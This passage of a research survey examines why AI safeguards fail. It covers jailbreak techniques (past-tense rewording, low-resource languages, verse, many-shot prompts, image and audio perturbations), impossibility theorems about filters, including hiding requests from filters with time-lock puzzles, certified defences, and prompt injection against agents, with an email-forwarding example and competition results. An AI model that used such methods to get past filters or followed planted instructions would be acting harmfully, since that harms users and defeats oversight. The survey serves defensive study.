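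ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a particular older classifier got wrong. Classifiers weaker than that one scored close to chance on it, but among stronger ones, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ordinary test images brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A collection of one model's failures, such as jailbreaks that worked on it, can therefore look very hard and soon become easy without anyone having solved the general problem.

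### Why generative models make the problem harder

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (February 2025), Rando and colleagues note that a decade of work left even the "toy" problem of pixel changes to images largely unsolved, though it had a clear goal and a bounded attacker. They argue that the problem is less clearly defined for generative models, and harder to solve and evaluate, so another decade could pass without meaningful progress.

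The problem is hard to define because nobody can specify the prompt set $P$ or the harm score $H$, and hard to solve because of the attacker's half of the min-max formula. A program can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the loss rises, but it cannot change a word by a similarly small amount. Researchers have to use a substitute goal, such as making the answer begin with agreement, and even then the search is often little better than random. Rando and colleagues note that the best attacks often come from human experts, whom developers cannot consult millions of times during training. Developers end up training against attacks they already know, which failed in the adaptive tests of published defences.

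Companies change their systems without announcing it, which makes robustness harder to evaluate. If an attack that worked in March fails in June, an outsider cannot tell whether the model has become more robust or the company has blocked that one attack.

One way around the search problem is to attack the model's internal numbers instead of its words. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, study this method, latent adversarial training, on language models used as classifiers. In place of altered text, the attacker looks for an altered internal state $\tilde{H}$ near the real one:

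$$\max_{\tilde{H} \in B(H(x),\,\varepsilon)} L(f_\theta(x;\tilde{H}), y)$$

$H(x)$ is the internal state that the text $x$ produces, and $B$ contains every state within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. The values in these states vary smoothly, so the step-by-step search from image research works here too. The search still requires a lot of computation, with eight attack steps taking about two-thirds of the total. The paper's shortcuts cut that total by 29.6% on average but moderately reduce robustness. A small distance inside the model also need not match any natural limit on prompts, just as a limit on pixel changes didn't cover snow.

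Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding study narrow, formal problems, such as attacks limited to a fixed number of added words. They note the objection that the field deliberately moved to real security problems, which were always messy. Both positions are reasonable. The forecast of little progress now looks too pessimistic for systems that companies host, because AISI's experts need far longer than before to break the best of them. However, that progress came mostly from added layers of defense, and nobody can calculate their worst-case behavior.

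### Can a model generalise from written rules?

The best reply to this pessimism is that a language model, unlike an image classifier, can understand what it is refusing. A classifier trained to resist pixel noise has no general concept of an attack to help it with snowy images, but a language model can read a rule against helping with weapons and recognise a request that breaks it, even when the request is written as a poem, as a riddle or in French. If the model applies the rule to the meaning of a request, its developer doesn't have to anticipate every wording.

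Some evidence suggests that robustness carries over to inputs unlike those tested. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, taught models the text of the company's safety rules and trained them to reason about those rules before answering. They reported fewer successful jailbreaks, fewer refusals of harmless requests and better generalisation to unfamiliar kinds of input. In a much smaller test, Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, added a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests however the user framed them. The attack success rate fell from 50% to 10% on one open model and from 45% to 5% on another. They used only 20 prompts per model and an automatic scorer with known faults, and they didn't check whether the models also refused harmless requests more often.

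A model can understand a request without knowing who sent it. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (May 2026) describes how the security company LayerX got Claude to attack a computer network by claiming to be testing the network's defences. Professional testers make the same claim truthfully, so a stricter rule would hinder them too. Better generalisation cannot solve this problem, because the honest and dishonest requests may be worded identically.

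### Why refusals spread less widely than abilities

Models sometimes refuse a request in one form and grant it in another, even when the meaning is plain. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but an attacker can look for a harmful request that the model can refuse only by going against its strong tendency to follow instructions. The model sometimes complies with such requests.

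Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model's general training covers kinds of input that its safety training does not. General training takes in a large part of the internet, with its many languages, codes and styles, while safety training uses far fewer examples. A model may therefore be able to answer in a language, code or style in which it was never trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

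Another explanation concerns where in the answer the refusal takes place. A language model produces an answer $y$ one word-piece at a time, so the probability of the whole answer to a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each factor is the probability of the next word-piece $y_t$, given the prompt and what the model has already written, $y_{<t}$. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had mostly changed the first few factors. The model had learned to open its reply to a harmful request with a refusal, which makes a harmless continuation likely. If something leads it to open differently, it tends to continue with a harmful answer, because safety training changed the later factors little.

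Qi and colleagues also trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. It resisted several kinds of attack better, so shallow refusal is an avoidable fault of the training method. Franco read harmful answers that began with a refusal, so a refusal at the start doesn't guarantee a safe ending. An output classifier that checks the answer throughout, as Anthropic's does, is less exposed to this weakness.

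### Languages, styles, length and media

Many tests have changed the form of a harmful request while keeping its meaning. Niloy and Rahaman gave seven open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 50 requests in each of five forms. The models gave harmful or partly harmful answers to 7.7% of direct requests, 8.0% of attempts to cancel their instructions, 14.0% of role-play requests, 53.4% of hypothetical scenarios and 62.3% of requests in disguised text, which included codes, ciphers and foreign languages.

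Those last two figures are probably too high. The automatic judge rated only 7.1% of the answers to disguised requests as fully harmful, and a preliminary human check found much lower rates of harm overall. The judge was also one of the seven models being tested. The pattern still fits mismatched generalisation, because four of the models gave no harmful answers to direct requests.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training data as in widely used ones. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that putting harmful requests into the past tense raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 1% to 88%, with 20 attempts per request and GPT-4 as the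 judge. Models trained on refusals of past-tense requests resisted them well, but the developer had to add those examples because refusal training in the present tense had not covered them.

Italian researchers also used verse to get past the safeguards of 31 AI systems, according to The Spokesman-Review. Piercosma Bisconti, who worked on the project, said that poetry is only one of many styles that would work. But a count of systems that failed at least once doesn't show how often each one fails.

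Robustness can also depend on the length of the prompt. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found that one class of attack succeeded more often as its prompts grew longer, following a fairly regular power law. Models can process such prompts only because developers have enabled them to process whole books, so a useful new ability also made a new form of attack possible.

Models that resist text attacks can still have the older weakness to altered images. In *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that automated text attacks often failed against safety-trained models, while small changes to an accompanying image easily succeeded. Attackers can follow gradients to adjust pixels gradually, which is harder with text because it is made of discrete tokens. Models that accept speech are vulnerable too. In *Best-of-N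 Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found that trying more random variations of a request made an attack more likely to succeed in text, images and audio.

In 2025 and 2026, the gap in robustness between tested and untested inputs narrowed most clearly for codes and other fixed disguises, which hardly ever worked in Franco's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Rewording has been harder to defend against, since a single persuasive rewrite of a request succeeded far more often.

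The evidence on long interactions is mixed. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better over long tasks, but some of AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol kept working throughout such tasks. It is less clear whether the gaps in tense and audio have closed, because finding out would require running the same test on old and new models.

Narrower gaps may also come more from better training coverage than from better generalisation. Anthropic, for instance, trained its classifier on translated and restyled examples. This helps against those forms, but success on them doesn't predict how the classifier will handle a form that nobody has thought of. A fairer test of generalisation would leave one language or style out of all safety training and then measure refusals in it.

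### Erasing a concept from an image generator

The same question arises for image generators, whose developers may want to stop a model from drawing nudity or imitating a living artist. A filter can block the relevant words, but a user can describe the picture in other words, and anyone with an open model can switch off the filter. Concept erasure changes the model itself instead of filtering its prompts.

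Most image generators start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, trained a copy of the generator to make a different prediction whenever the prompt names the unwanted concept $c$:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t, c) = \epsilon(x_t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t)\big]$$

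Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $\epsilon(x_t)$ is the noise the original model predicts without a prompt, and $\epsilon(x_t, c)$ is the noise it predicts when the prompt names the concept. The difference in brackets points towards the concept, so subtracting it, scaled by $\eta$, steers the picture away from the concept.

Concept erasure works well on prompts that name the concept, but it can fail on unseen inputs. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested seven erasure methods and recovered supposedly erased concepts from all of them without changing the models' parameters. The methods had apparently cut the connection between certain words and the concept while leaving the models much of their ability to draw it. Rando and colleagues argue more generally that a model's failure to produce something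 on request doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the min-max method to this problem in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. While erasing the concept, they searched for prompts that revive it, and the resulting model was harder to attack. On its own, this damaged ordinary pictures, so they added a training term to protect image quality. It is also hard to decide how much to erase, since a model that cannot draw any naked body may be of little use to a medical illustrator.

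### Attackers and accidents

Most of these failures came from people who were looking for them, but some happen to users who aren't trying to bypass safeguards. Deng and colleagues measured both kinds of failure in the same languages. In their accidental setting, someone who asks a question in their own language is more likely to get harmful content than an English speaker. In the deliberate setting, they combined translation with instructions meant to defeat the safeguards, and ChatGPT gave unsafe answers about 81% of the time and GPT-4 about 41%.

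Safeguards can also fail in long conversations when the user isn't trying to jailbreak the model. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may weaken as a conversation grows. It was writing about people in distress, who may talk to a chatbot for hours.

Models that accept images can also do poorly on ordinary inputs that differ from those tested. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of such models, notes that most benchmarks use everyday photographs and short English captions, and that performance may drop sharply on medical images, charts or screenshots. Benchmarks also rarely vary the wording of a question, so a good score doesn't show that the model handles the different ways people would naturally ask it.

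An average can hide accidental failures almost completely. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of sensitive questions in English and 3% in another language, and that only one question in a hundred is in the other language. The overall rate is 1.02%, barely above the English rate, although speakers of the other language face three times the risk. More safety training in that language would help its speakers for longer than it would hinder attackers, who would move on to another gap.

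## Is there a proof that the problem cannot be solved?

Attackers have so far found a new gap whenever developers closed an old one, but that doesn't prove that the next defence will fail. Several groups have looked for a proof that the problem cannot be solved. A model that refuses everything can't be successfully attacked, so each theorem starts from assumptions that exclude such a model, often by requiring the system to stay useful. The theorem's relevance to real systems depends on how well those assumptions fit them.

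### A small harmful part and a long prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a harmful and a harmless component:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

$P$ is the probability the model gives a text, and $P_-$ and $P_+$ are the probabilities under the harmful and harmless components. The weight $\alpha$ is the harmful component's share before any prompt. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small, but the theorem assumes it is never zero. It also assumes that the harmful component behaves badly after any prompt, and that the two components stay distinguishable however long the text becomes. Under these assumptions, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its harmful component, however small $\alpha$ is.

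The proof rests on Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that the harmful component is the source of a text $s$:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{harmful}\mid s)}{\Pr(\text{harmless}\mid s)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose the odds in favour of the harmful component over the harmless one start at one to a million, and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as probable under the harmful component. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by ten, so they are even after six sentences and a hundred to one in favour of the harmful component after eight. If better safety training cuts the starting odds a thousandfold, the attacker needs only three more sentences to reach the same odds.

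The theorem gives a number of sentences that is always enough:

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is a lower limit on how much each sentence adds, on average, to the logarithm of the odds. The model's behaviour has a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and $\varepsilon$ is how close the model's average score must come to the harmful component's. With the figures in the example and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, nine sentences are enough.

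For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\ln(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20, which would mean that a prompt of one to six sentences gives even odds of the bad behaviour. A direct test on one of these models gave about three sentences. But nobody can extract the harmful component from a real model, so the researchers substituted a copy trained to behave badly. The behaviours they tested were traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. The theorem is about a model's willingness to behave in a certain way, and no prompt can bring out knowledge that the model lacks.

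Some common precautions only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. A standing instruction to behave well lowers the odds of bad behavior, but the attacker can offset it with a proportional amount of text. In a conversation, the model's own refusals have the same effect. A developer could also generate many responses and release only the best-behaved one, but choosing the best of 1,000 adds just three sentences to the attacker's prompt in the example.

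A limit on prompt length could help more. If prompts in the example could have only two sentences, the odds would never rise above one to 10,000. But the theorem only gives a length that is sufficient for an attack to succeed. A shorter prompt might also work, so a limit below that length doesn't guarantee safety. Useful models also accept whole books as prompts. To keep the odds below even after 10,000 sentences like those in the example, the starting odds would have to be below one to $10^{10{,}000}$.

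The theorem covers a model with fixed parameters and no separate filter that can withhold every response, so adding such a filter changes the problem more fundamentally. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that some harm would remain even with a filter, because safety training lowers the probability of harmful outputs without making it zero, and a filter with limited computing power may miss some of what is left. When they gave their filters more computation, the measured rate of harmful output fell but levelled off above zero for every model. However, they identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining output could be harmless text that mentions something dangerous. A non-zero probability isn't alarming in itself, since an output with a chance of one in $10^{30}$ will never appear in practice. It matters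 only if an attacker can raise the probability, as in Wolf and colleagues' theorem.

### Judging text by its meaning

A filter outside the model has to decide whether a text is harmful. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can do this reliably when harm depends on what the text means. Their first argument concerns models that write computer programs. It uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property.

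Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. Someone could take any program that doesn't touch files, add a command at the end that deletes one, and use the checker to learn whether the original program ever finishes. But Alan Turing showed that no general method can determine that, so no such checker can exist.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, though checking programs is hard in practice too. The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A filter can still block any program it can't analyze, but it would then block some users' unusual but harmless programs.

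Their second argument applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any code the user specifies, and that an encoded answer is as harmful as the original if the user can decode it. Suppose a filter allows the sentence "It is sunny today" but blocks a homework tutor from telling a pupil that the answer is 391. Some code turns the blocked sentence into the allowed one. A filter that checks only the output, without information about which codes the pupil can reverse, must therefore block the sentence about the weather too. The same reasoning applies to all other sentences, so the only consistent rules are to allow everything or nothing.

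A pupil who arranged for "sunny" to mean 391 must already have known the answer. A code can teach its user something new only if it works on messages that the user hasn't seen, as encryption does. Glukhov and colleagues recognise this restriction. They also say that the strict result doesn't cover a filter that examines the prompt and the answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Such a filter may notice the request for a code, but judging every possible instruction is difficult for the same reason that judging programs is.

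Their third argument doesn't depend on codes. A pupil who wants to know 17 × 23 can ask the tutor for 17 × 20 in one conversation and 17 × 3 in another, then add 340 and 51. Each answer is an intermediate step that the tutor may give, and the pupil still ends up with the forbidden result. In general, a forbidden text $w$ may be a combination of permitted parts:

$$w = S(e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n)$$

where $e_1$ to $e_n$ are the parts and $S$ is the way they fit together. A filter that checks each part separately sees neither $S$ nor the other parts. In the extreme case, two permitted answers, such as yes and no, are enough to convey any text one binary digit at a time, provided that no filter stops the questions.

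The attacker has to know $S$, and sometimes $S$ is the hard part. For example, a model that supplies the alphabet doesn't help an attacker write a dangerous document, because only someone who already knows the document can put the letters in order. Splitting a task therefore helps someone who understands the whole plan but lacks some pieces more than it helps a novice. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer-security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Monitoring can connect requests made in separate conversations, unless the attacker also spreads them over several accounts or companies.

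### Hiding a request from a weaker filter

A filter runs on every message, so companies want it to use much less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some models have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. They assume a plentiful supply of varied, innocent prompts, most of which the filter must accept. They also assume that the filter's developers may query the model while building the filter, but that the filter has no access to the model's parameters when it runs.

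The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set and slow to solve. The best-known kind asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. Anyone can find the answer by squaring $r$ again and again, $t$ times in all. Cryptographers believe that no one can do it much faster without the two primes, even with many processors, and the theorem depends on that unproven assumption.

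The puzzle's setter knows the primes and so has a shortcut. For example, if $r = 2$, $t = 10$ and $n = 77$, which is 7 × 11, squaring $r$ ten times modulo $n$ gives 16. Someone who knows the primes can replace the exponent $2^{10}$, or 1,024, with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and $2^4$ is 16. Real puzzles use very large primes, and their setters can choose $t$ so that solving the puzzle without the shortcut takes longer than the filter is allowed to run.

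In the proof, a prompt that reads like an innocent one conceals a harmful request locked by such a puzzle. The model has time to solve it, and the filter doesn't. For any sufficiently fast filter $F$, the theorem gives

$$\Pr[F \text{ accepts an innocent prompt}] \approx \Pr[F \text{ accepts a concealed request}]$$

A filter that accepts 99% of innocent prompts will therefore accept about 99% of the concealed requests too.

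The result holds only for some models. Ball and colleagues construct a model that searches every prompt for a concealed puzzle, solves it and obeys what it finds, and they acknowledge that this behaviour is contrived. An ordinary chatbot would do this only if someone told it to, and the filter could read that instruction. Ball and colleagues reply that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

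Related theorems cover models that cooperate with the attacker, for instance because the two share a secret key. Even filters with far more computing time then fail. This assumption reasonably describes a model that someone has tampered with, but not one whose developer is trying to make it safe.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check outputs. For every model there is another, about as fast, whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof defines harm so that it depends on a concealed puzzle, which is an extreme version of a real difficulty. The consequences of a complicated business plan, for example, may be hard to judge from its text. The theorem hardly applies to a clear set of dangerous instructions, and Ball and colleagues agree that an output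 filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

The theorem is narrower than its description in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), which presented the work as applying to any filter-based system and any future technology. The theorem doesn't show that every model has concealed requests of this kind, and it doesn't cover filters with access to the model's internal state, such as the linear probe in Anthropic's newer system. A probe can use what the model has computed while solving a puzzle, although it isn't guaranteed to detect the danger.

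The main theorem also doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a filter would still need the untrusted model, and who would ensure the filter itself was safe. They would still need the model because a large classifier trained only to recognise weapons requests cannot do the model's other work. The more serious objection to such a filter is its cost.

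### Theorems that depend on smoothness

Some defences rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a rewriter cannot both leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every output safe if it is continuous, meaning that similar prompts always get similar rewrites. They assume that the space of prompts is connected, so that someone could move from any prompt to any other without a jump.

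The proof is easy to follow if prompts are points on a line from 0 to 1, the harm score equals the position, and anything below 0.5 counts as safe. The rewriter must leave safe prompts such as 0.4, 0.49 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and 0.5 doesn't count as safe.

A prompt exactly at the threshold does little harm, so Bhatt and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if harm rises steeply enough compared with the rewriter's ability to reduce it. They checked the theory with proof software, which confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions but not that the assumptions describe real systems. Text comes in separate pieces, and a classifier that answers one prompt and refuses the next makes the kind of jump that the main theorem's assumptions rule out. Bhatt and colleagues exclude such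 classifiers from their result, along with safety training, output filters and human review.

There is also a version for finite sets, which does not require smoothness. It shows that a rewriter that makes every prompt safe must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one, and so lose information. That loss can be acceptable, because a developer may be content to give every harmful prompt the same refusal.

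*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) describes a trade-off between safety and usefulness inside the model. It treats the model as a real-analytic function, whose values in one small region determine its values everywhere connected to that region. No setting of the parameters can then exactly satisfy one rule on harmful inputs and a different rule on harmless ones.

The theorem excludes perfect separation but leaves open how close a model can come to it, which is what a developer needs to know. For example, the function $1/(1+e^{-100x})$ is real-analytic, so it cannot be exactly 0 on one side of $x = 0$ and exactly 1 on the other. Yet it is below 0.00005 when $x$ is −0.1 and above 0.9999 when $x$ is 0.1.

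### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

The trade-off between robustness and accuracy in image classifiers might come from poor training methods, or it might be unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a case where such a trade-off is unavoidable.

Every example in the artificial data has the label +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and the attacker cannot change it enough to matter. There are also many weak features, each with a mean slightly above zero when the label is +1 and slightly below zero when it is −1. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean 0.03 away from zero and a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the same sign as the label about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.06 towards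 the wrong label reverses the signal, and a classifier that relies on their average becomes almost always wrong.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this. If its ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where $p$ is how often the strong feature is right. With $p$ at 95%, a classifier that is at least 99% accurate on ordinary data can be right about at most 19% of attacked examples. One that uses only the strong feature gets 95% in both cases.

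The strong feature is wrong in 5% of examples, and to reach 99% accuracy overall, a classifier must get at least four-fifths of these right by relying on the weak features. An attacker can take an example where the strong feature is right and reverse the weak ones. The altered example looks just like an ordinary example of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier mislabels it at least four-fifths of the time. More training data can't help, because the two cases look the same.

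This proves that some tasks have an inherent trade-off, but not that recognising photographs is one of them. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar pattern in 18 real image classifiers. On its fitted curve, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% roughly halves the change an attacker needs to make. That is a correlation among existing designs, and better training could break it. People seem to be both accurate and robust, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that humans would correctly label about 96% of the valid attacked pictures. However, Tsipras and colleagues argue that people are less accurate than machines on some tests, possibly because machines use fragile clues that people ignore.

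*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the trade-off to shortcuts, such as recognising a cow by the grass around it, and argues that models should rely on causes that remain valid when conditions change. This would help where the fragile clues are accidental. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, however, ignoring the weak features lowers ordinary accuracy from over 99% to 95%. The causal proposal partly deals with this by changing the goal to accuracy under altered conditions, so it is better described as a reason to accept the lower accuracy than as a way to avoid it.

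The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a request that honest and dishonest users word identically. Unless the model can check who is asking, it can't refuse the dishonest users without also refusing the honest ones.

### What a certificate guarantees

The theorems so far set limits on defences, but defenders can also sometimes prove that no attack within a stated set can change a result. Such a proof is called certified robustness, and it holds even against attackers who adapt, know the whole design and have unlimited computing power.

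For images, a common method is randomised smoothing. The program adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. A small change to the picture makes little difference to the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half, no change smaller than

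$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma$ at 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and $p$ at 99%, $R$ is about 0.58. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, that is a change of less than 3 out of 255 in each.

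Erase-and-Check is a certified defence against attacks that add a short string to the end of a harmful text request. A safety filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last word-piece, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit. The program blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker added no more word-pieces than the limit, one version must be the original request. So if the filter catches 95% of unaltered harmful requests, the program catches at least 95% of the same requests with any addition within the limit. With a limit of 20 word-pieces, 21 checks cover all of the roughly $10^{100}$ possible additions. But harmless prompts also go through 21 checks. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the program blocks 19% of harmless prompts.

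The theorem behind the certificate is correct, but it does not cover attackers who reword the request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested Erase-and-Check on jailbreaks that work through the meaning of the whole prompt. Deleting up to half of the text, 198 word-pieces on average, made no difference because the remaining text had the same effect. In the 15.7% of records that fell outside the theorem's conditions for this reason, the defence missed about 32% of the successful jailbreaks.

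Other recent proofs also depend on restricting the attack. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves a limit on how often small, local changes to the input can reverse a model's decision, but offers only an empirical model for other attacks. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyzes smoothing theoretically for language models, including closed ones. Any smoothing guarantee for text needs an assumption about how random changes affect an attack, because scrambling a few letters may ruin a carefully computed string of gibberish but not a persuasive story.

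To certify a defence against every rewording, researchers would need a measure of distance between meanings. It would have to place a request very close to its French translation, though nearly every word differs, and far from a version that only replaces "prevent" with "cause". A language model can estimate such distances, but an attacker can then look for texts whose distances it gets wrong, so the proof would be only as reliable as the model. Researchers would also still lack an exact definition of harm.

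### From existence to a practical threat

A proof that an attack exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. Suppose a model misbehaves only after one particular string of 20 word-pieces. The model isn't perfectly robust, but an attacker who guessed a billion strings a second would need more than $10^{83}$ years on average to find it. Some of the proofs do more than show that an attack exists. Wolf and colleagues' method produced working prompts for a Llama model, but it depends on having a good substitute for the harmful component. The concealed requests in Ball and colleagues' proof take little computation to create, but the proof depends on a model built to obey them.

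No theorem yet proves that a language model is secure by the standards cryptographers accept, so the effort needed to attack a real model has to be measured by experiment. AISI's finding that attack time rose from ten minutes to seven hours is consistent with all of these theorems, but none of them could have predicted it. The theorems also don't measure harm, because an output that crosses a formal threshold may contain only information that a search engine would supply.

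The theorems are more useful as a guide to design, because their assumptions show what a narrow filter lacks. A defence that reads the prompt and answer together, examines the model's internal state or connects requests across conversations has information that at least one of the proofs assumes it lacks. Anthropic's classifiers already do the first two. Developers who say that full robustness is probably impossible may well be right, but their best evidence is experts' repeated success at defeating safeguards in tests, rather than the theorems.

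## Can an agent that reads untrusted text be protected?

Most of those theorems concern a user who wants something harmful from a model. In a prompt injection, the user wants something ordinary, such as a summary of their emails, and is usually the victim. Refusal training gives that user little protection, because the planted instruction may ask for something no developer would forbid, such as forwarding an email. That is harmful only if the user didn't want the email forwarded.

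Suppose Maya asks her email assistant to find out where Saturday's picnic is and send the address to her brother Sam. The assistant searches her inbox and opens two messages that mention picnics. One, from her choir, gives the address. The other is a bakery's newsletter with a hidden instruction for AI assistants to forward it to everyone in the reader's address book. If the attack works, the assistant sends Sam the address but also forwards the newsletter to all of Maya's contacts. Maya has done nothing unusual, and she may not find out until someone complains.

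The model receives the developer's instructions, Maya's request and both emails as one sequence of tokens. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens too, and the model uses the same process on the whole sequence to predict the next token. It has learned to treat emails as information, and usually does, but nothing prevents it from treating one as instructions.

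Databases once had a similar problem. Programs send them commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, someone types part of a command into a box meant for, say, a surname. A carelessly written website pastes this text into its own command, and the database runs the result. Websites can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command first and leave a gap for the surname, so the database treats whatever arrives in the gap as a surname. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues that language models have no equivalent protection because they don't distinguish between instructions and data.

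### What attackers have managed

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on agents built on two small open models. In each of the 100 cases, a tool returned text containing a planted instruction, for example to make a payment or to send the user's health records to a stranger. The attacker had full access to the model and the defence, and adjusted the planted text to get past both. Against each defence, these attacks succeeded in more than half of the cases.

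Even without a defence, the agent built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters followed the injected instructions in only 9% of the fixed attacks, which made it look safe. A detector trained to recognise injections caught 61% of the fixed attacks but at most 10% of the adapted ones.

Someone who emails a commercial assistant can't inspect the model, so they have much less to work with. But Nasr and colleagues later broke most of the 12 defences they studied on larger models too, sometimes seeing only the system's text and actions, so full access to the model doesn't explain the whole result.

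*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger test, a month-long public competition that Gray Swan ran in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 models in 44 scenarios, such as getting a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model broke its rules repeatedly. The paper reports a higher overall attack success rate, 12.7%, because it counts sessions with an agent instead of single attempts.

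Participants' success rate was 27.1% when they planted instructions in material that the agent would read and 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants could choose where to spend their effort, so this comparison is only approximate, but planted instructions were at least three times as successful in every category where participants tried both.

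The competition was an adaptive test, since participants saw results immediately and could revise their attacks. The organisers then turned 4,700 successful attacks into a fixed benchmark and replayed them against 19 models. Most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same company shared weaknesses. An attacker can therefore practise on one model before attacking another.

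By mid-2026, Claude models had achieved perfect or near-perfect scores on this benchmark for several releases, so Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 replaced it with a newer collection of attacks from Gray Swan's competitions.

### Newer models and repeated attempts

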